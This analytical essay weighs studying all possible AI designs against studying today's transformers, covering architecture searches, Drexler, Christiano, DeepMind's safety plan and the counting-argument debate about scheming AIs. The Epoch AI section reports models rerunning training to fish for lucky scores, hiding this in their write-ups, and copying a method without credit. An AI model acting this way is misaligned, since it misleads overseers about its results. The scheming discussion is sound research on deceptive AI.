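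Hanson's evidence is weaker now than when he wrote, because the leading developers have kept the transformer and modified it. He also thought that more hardware and data alone would not turn language models into generally capable systems. Developers did add something else, but the most important addition, reinforcement learning, changes how the models are trained, not their architecture.

Hanson also suggests tracking progress by giving every possible architecture a probability before looking at how well it performs, and then recording the values for each new system. If new systems kept having improbable architectures, developers would be searching far from where they started. But these probabilities would depend on the language researchers used to describe architectures, just as Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the reference machine. A language with a single symbol for "attention", for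 example, would make the transformer much more probable.

### Arguing from limits

Some conclusions can be proved without relying on a trend or a known design. The researcher states a task exactly, lists assumptions about how a system may do it, and proves a minimum that every system meeting those assumptions must reach. For example, any system that sorts eight items by comparing pairs needs at least 16 comparisons in the worst case.

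Another example is a system that reads a million random bits once and then has to repeat them. There are 2^1,000,000 possible strings. If two of them left the system in the same state, it would repeat at least one of them wrongly, so it needs at least a million bits of memory. This is true of a transformer, a brain, or a machine that nobody has thought of yet. In Kimi K3, each linear-attention head keeps a table of 16,384 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is 262,144 bits, so one such table can't do this task, however it is trained.

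Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result about planning when actions have uncertain effects. If some widely believed conjectures in computer science are true, no circuit of very low depth and reasonable size can solve every problem of this kind. A design that could solve them all would therefore need many steps one after another, whatever it was made of. The result does not determine whether those steps happen in readable text, in hidden numbers or in a separate planning program.

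These arguments fail when a design doesn't meet one of their assumptions. A system that can reread the million bits doesn't have to remember them. The size limit on circuits is needed because an enormous circuit could look up every answer in relatively few steps, as Block's machine does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept there may be other loopholes they haven't thought of. A limit for the hardest cases may also matter little for the cases people care about, since most real plans are much easier than the hardest ones.

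### Searching for designs automatically

Researchers can also have a program propose, build and test designs. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to write descriptions of other networks. Their software built each described network, trained it to classify small photographs and used its accuracy as the first network's reward. After 12,800 networks, the best one had an error rate of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than the best earlier network of a similar design.

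The gain was small for so much computation. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking designs at random could compete with leading search methods. People had chosen the building blocks so well that even random combinations were often good. AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, gave its search much more freedom by starting with basic mathematical operations instead of layers. It rediscovered a two-layer neural network and the standard way of training it.

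In newer searches, language models propose the designs and write the code. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that designs forms of linear attention, the fixed-size memory that K3 uses in most of its layers. It proposed a design, tested it, analysed the result and used what it learned in the next proposal. In 1,773 experiments it found 105 designs that Xu and colleagues call state-of-the-art. The best improved on DeltaNet, an existing design, by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 did.

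*ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports a search with the same two totals, 1,773 rounds and 105 successes, so it is almost certainly the same search and should not count as a second success. It adds that the system began with about 150 notes from 100 papers on efficient sequence models. Automatic checks ensured that no design had access to the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers then picked five of the 105 designs for larger tests.

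*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a smaller search by a stronger model. Sixteen AI researchers, all running on GPT-6 Astra, shared 80 rounds of research. Each had one turn, then a selection rule chose who went next. Rules of this type favour researchers whose earlier ideas worked, but give a bonus to those who have had few turns. Designs that needed more computation received less training text, so no design could win just by using more computation. The search used networks with about 150 million weights, and the best design was then used in a network with 1.3 billion.

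None of these searches left the known families. Zoph and Le's search produced image classifiers much like those people had designed, AutoML-Zero arrived at a familiar network, and the searches of 2025 and 2026 were aimed only at improving linear attention. This pattern is weak evidence about what language models could find, because nobody had asked them to look elsewhere. It does fit Anthropic's assessment, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts.

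In a large search, the best design can also score well by luck. If 1,773 designs were all equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best would still score about 3.4 standard deviations above the average. Retesting the winners from scratch, as the larger tests do, shows how much of a gain is real.

### A test of invention

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested something closer to invention. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had to develop a new method for the last stage of training a language model and beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

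On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a lucky score. If a method's score has a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. A search that relies on such models to report their own results could therefore fill up with designs that don't work.

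Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised SDPO. Both did better, but neither fully solved the task. Astra got the highest score by partly copying SDPO without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the human result when Epoch AI gave it the paper, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

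This was one task with one human method as the standard, and it concerned training, not architecture. It is still an informative contrast with the linear-attention searches, which began from a good design and could test many small changes against a clear score. Sol and Fable 5 had to come up with a different idea and had time for far fewer experiments.

### Checking earlier expectations

Earlier attempts to foresee new kinds of AI can now be compared with what was built, starting with the ten kinds of system that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues listed in 2020. A language-model agent of 2026 can hold a conversation, write a story, act on a computer and extend a person's memory. It is also an estimator when it grades an essay, a provider when another program sends it requests, an extractor when it searches a company's files and an optimiser when it works out a timetable. Several copies that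 divide up a job make a swarm. Only "organism" clearly doesn't fit, because the agent doesn't ordinarily live off its surroundings or reproduce.

The list therefore covered what such a system does, but did not indicate that one system would do nearly all of it. This matters for safety because someone who assessed a chatbot only as a dialoguer would check whether it gives bad advice, but would have no reason to check whether it can break into another company's computers.

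In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers which approaches would contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose several. Of the roughly 170 who replied, about 48% chose cognitive science and 42% chose integrated cognitive architectures. About 40% chose neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets. Those last three account for much of what made language models possible, while the two most popular answers contributed little to them.

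The survey had no option for predicting text, although the idea already existed. Marcus Hutter, who defined AIXI, had funded a prize since 2006 for compressing part of Wikipedia, on the grounds that compressing text well requires understanding it. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, by giving short codes to the words it expects. So at least one school had identified the right task, but it did not have the architecture or the computing power to show how far that task would lead.

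### Drexler's services model

The most thorough extrapolation from this period is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler started from the fact that people produce AI through research and development and use it to perform tasks, and he extended the trend of automation. People can automate the tasks of AI research too, so progress should speed up as better tools help to build better tools, without any system having to modify itself. This process would lead to services for nearly every task, including the development of new services. Agents would be one type of product among many, whereas many writers had imagined superintelligence as a single agent that rewrites itself.

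For example, a company developing a new medicine might use one service to design molecules, a second to predict side effects and a third to plan trials. Each would have a limited job, and people would choose among the results. Drexler's example of a safe service is translation, which could become superhuman without pursuing any goals in the world.

The part about research has held up well. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout the development of new models, and that it ran the final stage of training for a smaller model, Luna, on its own. The improvement comes from a company's people and tools, not from a program that rewrites itself.

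Drexler was less accurate about how the systems would be structured. He argued that developers can best build broad abilities by combining well-focused ones, and that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value. Critics replied that a large integrated system might outperform a collection of specialised ones, and that customers would want agents anyway. So far the critics have been closer to the truth on both points. The strongest systems of 2026 are general models that people direct to one task after another, and companies compete to sell them as agents.

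One could defend Drexler by saying that he deliberately described services and left their implementation open. A customer who sees only a translated letter can't tell whether it came from a dedicated translator or a general model, so a general model can provide all the services Drexler expected. But his case for safety depended partly on the implementation. A program that can only translate can't attack another company, while a general model used as a translator may be able to. Drexler also meant his account partly as advice. Developers who ignored it showed that it was a poor prediction of what they would build, but it may still have been good advice.

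## Whether to study the whole range or the design now in use

Drexler reasoned carefully from the AI of 2019 and still misjudged the structure of the systems that followed. Researchers can respond to this risk by studying the whole range of possible AIs, so that their conclusions don't depend on a guess about what comes next. Or they can concentrate on the design developers use now, because the systems that matter most may closely resemble it.

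### Humans as a dot on the map

Sloman wanted a survey of possible minds to explain how their abilities differ. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thought that the word "AI" misleads people. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, a 2008 essay, he argues that humans form a natural class because we all share one brain architecture. "AI" covers everything outside that small class, so he compares it to a word for everything that isn't a duck. Two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. People and petunias at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years.

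Yudkowsky thinks people generalise about all minds mainly because they imagine themselves in the mind's place. They predict that it will do what they would do, or they think of a reason not to do something and conclude that no mind would do it.

Arbital is an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to set up. Its entry *Mind design space is wide* argues that if a design involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs, a number with about 301 million digits. Each design is a possible counterexample to the claim that every mind has some property, and a possible example to support the claim that at least one mind has it.

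### Whether the chances are independent

The number of possible designs can be far larger than the number of independent chances for a rule to fail. If each design had an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of breaking the rule, an exception would be practically certain. But suppose that only 20 of the billion binary choices affect whether a design breaks it. The designs then fall into 2^20, or about a million, cases, and all the designs within a case obey the rule or break it together. If each case has a one-in-a-trillion chance of breaking the rule, the chance of any exception is about one in a million, however many designs the other choices add.

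Some claims, such as the lower bound on comparison sorting, cannot be false. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he says only that almost any *logically consistent* property belongs to some mind.

So the huge number doesn't measure how doubtful a claim about all minds is. The argument works best against claims based on a few examples or on imagination, because someone who has seen only one design can't tell which choices matter.

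Arbital also says that most minds may well share some property that people dislike, but that it may still be possible to find an unusual design without it.

### The leading design may change

A more practical reason to study the range is that research on today's design could be out of date before it is finished. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates when the next big advance will come using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. Language models based on transformers are nine years old, so by this rule an equally exciting advance has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance within three. An advance as big as deep learning has a 50% chance of arriving within 16 years and a 25% chance within five.

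These figures fit a simple formula. If a design has led for t years, the chance that it will lead for at least x more years is t/(t + x). For t = 9 and x = 5, that is 9/14, or 64%. Safety research may take about five years to catch up with a new approach, so a researcher who started now would have a 36% chance of seeing a comparable advance before catching up. The formula is crude because it uses only the design's age.

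Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects a change of this kind. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many of them agree, if asked, that the algorithms might change, but answer every other question as if they won't. His *Foom & Doom 2* explains why a change would matter. Language models get most of their competence from imitating people, which makes it easy to get them to be helpful and honest. A brain-like AI would get all its competence from reinforcement learning, so the same methods might not work.

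*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* makes a similar point with older systems, arguing that nobody would study the computer-controlled opponents in shooting games from the 2000s, or the networks that recognised handwritten digits in the 2010s, to find out which algorithms a language model uses. The argument is convincing about algorithms but less so about the results of training, because good test scores hid differences in behaviour in both BERT and Claude Opus 4.8.

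### Google DeepMind's assumption

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, instead assumes that the current paradigm will continue. It defines this paradigm as one in which developers scale up computing power and data, use learning and search to turn these into abilities, and keep finding more efficient algorithms.

The assumption could fail if progress stalled. Against this, the plan cites estimates that the computing power of the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms had halved the amount needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If both trends lasted five years, the combined effect would equal having about 185,000 times as much computing power (1,024 × 181). The plan also cites a study of four possible obstacles (electricity, chips, data and the minimum time a network needs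 for each training step), which concluded that a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030.

The assumption could also fail if a new paradigm replaced the current one. Google DeepMind's researchers think this unlikely because companies have already invested heavily in machines and skills for the current approach, and further progress will give them less reason to fund an alternative. The researchers also know of no alternative that comes close to matching it. But they acknowledge that rising costs might push developers towards something cheaper, and that science has gone through many paradigm shifts. They would have to rethink their plan fundamentally if the paradigm changed, whereas stalled progress would make the plan less necessary.

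This definition of the paradigm is very loose. The plan's two examples of an alternative are systems that hardly learn and computer copies of human brains. Learned world models would count as part of the current paradigm, and the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects probably would too. The loose definition makes the assumption more likely to be true but less useful, because the assumption could hold even if most findings about transformers became obsolete.

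Parts of the plan rely on narrower facts. For example, the plan does not directly address the risk that a model's goals drift as it reasons, partly because current architectures sacrifice long sequential reasoning so that developers can train them on many tokens in parallel. A new architecture could remove that reason without ending the paradigm.

### Christiano's bet on known methods

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an earlier case for studying known methods in *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016). He defined "prosaic" AGI as a system that can replicate human behaviour but involves no fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance that people would build one at more than 10%. He argued that this was enough to make prosaic AGI the largest focus of alignment research, partly because whatever people did build would probably use many of the same techniques.

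Timing strengthened the case for studying known methods, because powerful AI was more likely to be built with them if it arrived early. Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment work would matter perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as it would if it arrived later. If early arrival has a 30% chance, it accounts for 0.3 × 10 = 3 units of the work's expected value, compared with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for later arrival, or 81% of the total.

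Christiano also set a limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing a future system's details. If the most likely architecture has a 40% chance of being used, a researcher can bet on it and be right 40% of the time. Knowing the architecture in advance would therefore make the work at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as efficient. If 2^1,000,000,000 designs were equally likely, the formula would give no useful limit. Christiano was thinking of the few large-scale architectures that developers might choose, while Yudkowsky was thinking of every possible design.

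Studying the whole range also gives researchers fewer useful results. If Yudkowsky is right, few interesting claims hold for all minds, and the proven ones, such as the good regulator theorem, may reveal little about a particular system. Someone deciding how to monitor a chatbot needs to know much more about it. Theorems with stronger assumptions are more informative but apply to fewer designs.

### The evidence up to December 2026

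Google DeepMind's assumption has held for the 20 months since it published the plan, as the strongest general systems are still transformers trained with reinforcement learning. Christiano's bet has done well too. Developers built today's coding agents mostly by scaling up and refining known learning methods, so research on those methods applied to the right kind of system. The transformer appeared a year after he wrote, but he had expected architectural details to change.

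Some of those details, however, matter for safety and have already changed. Kimi K3's linear attention, DiffusionGemma's out-of-order revisions and the loops reported in OpenAI's Astra all fit Google DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm. But loops allow more sequential computation inside a model. That matters both for the plan's reason for setting goal drift aside and for how much of the reasoning people can read.

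This record supports studying the present design, as long as the research includes changes developers could easily make. The record does not yet test Byrnes's main prediction, which is about superintelligence.

### Some, most and likely

People on both sides often confuse three claims about a property, and each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Some possible AI has the property | One working example, or a proof that such a design exists |
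| Most possible AIs have it | A count of designs, with a rule for how much weight each one gets |
| The AIs people are likely to build have it | Knowledge of how developers choose and train their designs |

A property can be common among possible designs without being likely in actual ones. The discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, the vast majority might produce one without legs. Yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs, because legs are useful.

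The share of possible designs that have a property can differ greatly from the share of trained systems that have it. Suppose 99% of designs have the property, and training is k times as likely to produce any particular design without it as any particular design with it. The share of trained systems with the property is then 99/(99 + k).

| k | Share of trained systems with the property |
|---|---|
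| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

Factors this large are realistic. In a network strongly biased towards simple functions, a function that is 14 bits simpler than another is about 16,000 times as likely. But training may also favour the property, in which case more than 99% of trained systems will have it.

### Counting the goals an AI might have

The best-known dispute over these claims concerns scheming. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a schemer as an AI that does well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer that scores well must want something fairly specific, such as the coins or the reward itself, but a schemer might want paperclips, staples or happiness, because it collects coins only to gain the power to pursue that goal later. More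 kinds of schemer than non-schemer would therefore score well. The conclusion of the "strict" counting argument is that, other things being equal, training will produce a schemer.

Carlsmith himself doubts that step. He points out that most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but factories still build cars. He also imagines someone going out to eat in a town with many more Chinese restaurants than Mexican ones. If the town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one and no others, the chance of a Chinese meal is 91% if each restaurant is equally likely, but 50% if each cuisine is.

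He relies more on a version he calls "hazy", and he admits it is unprincipled and informal. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids it. He put the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has been through standard training on long, varied tasks.

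Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), on the AI Optimists blog, that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalise. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the examples. A function picked at random from these would get about one in 20,000 of the other questions right, but the real network generalised.

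Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training examples almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new ones. Some of these networks had weights close to those of an ordinary network that scored 98.5%. Even so, ordinary training avoids networks that generalise this badly.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome an equal probability when there is no known reason to favour any of them. They also doubt that an AI will have a separate goal that training could set to almost anything. They expect it to learn many habits for different situations, and people may or may not describe acting on those habits as pursuing a goal. They put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

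### Functions, programs and chords

Several researchers replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the weights rather than functions, because training sets the weights and many settings can compute the same function. Suppose a network can store 20,000 bits and needs 1,000 of them for the rules of addition. The other 19,000 can have any values, so 2^19,000 settings add correctly. A network that stores 992 separate answers needs about 14.3 bits for each, or 14,174 in total, which leaves only 2^5,826 settings. Counted this way, networks that add correctly far outnumber those that memorise.

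A sensible count can therefore predict generalisation. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Byrnes argued that favouring rules with more settings amounts to favouring simpler rules, because a simpler rule leaves more bits free. But this doesn't make the strict argument about goals work. A schemer's goal may take fewer bits to specify, but the schemer also needs the ability to plan and deceive. Byrnes answers that any powerful AI would have that ability anyway. Even so, a schemer has to spend time using it, and the count of settings doesn't include that time.

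*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* makes a more general point with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random straight line between two points on a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on that circle.

| How the line is chosen | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Two random endpoints on the circle | 1/3 |
| A random point along a radius as its midpoint | 1/2 |
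| A random point anywhere inside the circle as its midpoint | 1/4 |

Each method treats its own possibilities as equally likely, so the question has no single answer until someone says how to pick the line. A "random goal" is just as ambiguous. One commenter objected that goals compatible with human survival would be a tiny share under almost any reasonable description. The author replied that this is another counting argument, about descriptions instead of goals. The objection still has some force, since a conclusion that holds under many descriptions is more credible than one that depends on a single choice. But the choice can matter a great deal, as in the addition example, where counting settings instead of functions reverses the answer.

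### What the count establishes

If scheming is a workable strategy, the count shows that many different goals are compatible with good behaviour in training, but not how likely each goal is. To work that out, we need to know what training selects for.

A small change to training can sometimes separate two goals. In one experiment, a game-playing agent learned to run right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a few percent of training rounds fixed the problem, because running right and collecting the coin required different behaviour in those rounds and could be rewarded differently.

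Carlsmith gives a more extreme example, in which there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training step could halve the possibilities, 100 steps would be enough to overcome that advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million. But a successful schemer behaves like an honest model in training, so rewarding good answers does not separate the two, and training has to select on some other difference. The best candidate is the extra reasoning a schemer needs to work out that pretending will serve its goals and to watch for opportunities to stop. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, and suggests that developers could increase the disadvantage by giving models less time to think.

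The same difficulty weakens the comparison with memorising. Researchers know that networks generalise from testing them on new examples, which a network that had only memorised its training data would fail. A schemer would try to pass such tests. The success of deep learning is therefore good evidence against the strict count as a method, but much weaker evidence that trained models aren't schemers.

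The failure of an argument for scheming doesn't justify an estimate of 0.1% either. Moving from 25% to 0.1% changes the odds from 1 to 3 to 1 to 999, which requires evidence 333 times as likely if the model is not a schemer as if it is. (The two estimates also make different assumptions about the AI, so they aren't exactly comparable.) Belrose and Pope do offer some evidence about training. They say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would be bad at long chains of if-then reasoning, and that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do. But today's reasoning models can work through long chains in the text they write, so the first point is now much weaker.

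The hazy argument is a reasonable way to ask for evidence, and Carlsmith used it roughly that way, but it can't support a precise probability, high or low.

### Which decisions favour each focus

These distinctions also matter for policy. In a 2024 memo, Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, worried that some policy proposals in Washington rested on unsound arguments, and he criticized the counting arguments in particular. The possibility that some AI might scheme justifies testing for it, but a forecast that AIs will scheme needs evidence about how developers train them.

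| Decision | What it depends on | Better focus |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a finished model | What that model does | The present design |
| How to monitor next year's models | What their likely designs do | The present design and small changes to it |
| Which systems a long-lasting law should cover | What some future AI might do | The whole range |
| Whether to treat a danger as impossible | What every AI must do | The whole range, through proof |

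For research, the choice depends partly on how long a project will take. By the Lindy formula, the chance that today's design still leads at the end is 90% for a one-year project, 64% for a five-year project and 50% for a nine-year project. Suppose results about today's design become worthless once something replaces it, while more general results remain useful. A five-year general project is then better only if its results would be worth more than 64% of what the specific results would be worth if the design still led. Some specific results will carry over to later designs, which raises that threshold. A shorter project raises it too, so most work that must produce results within a year or two should focus on the present design.
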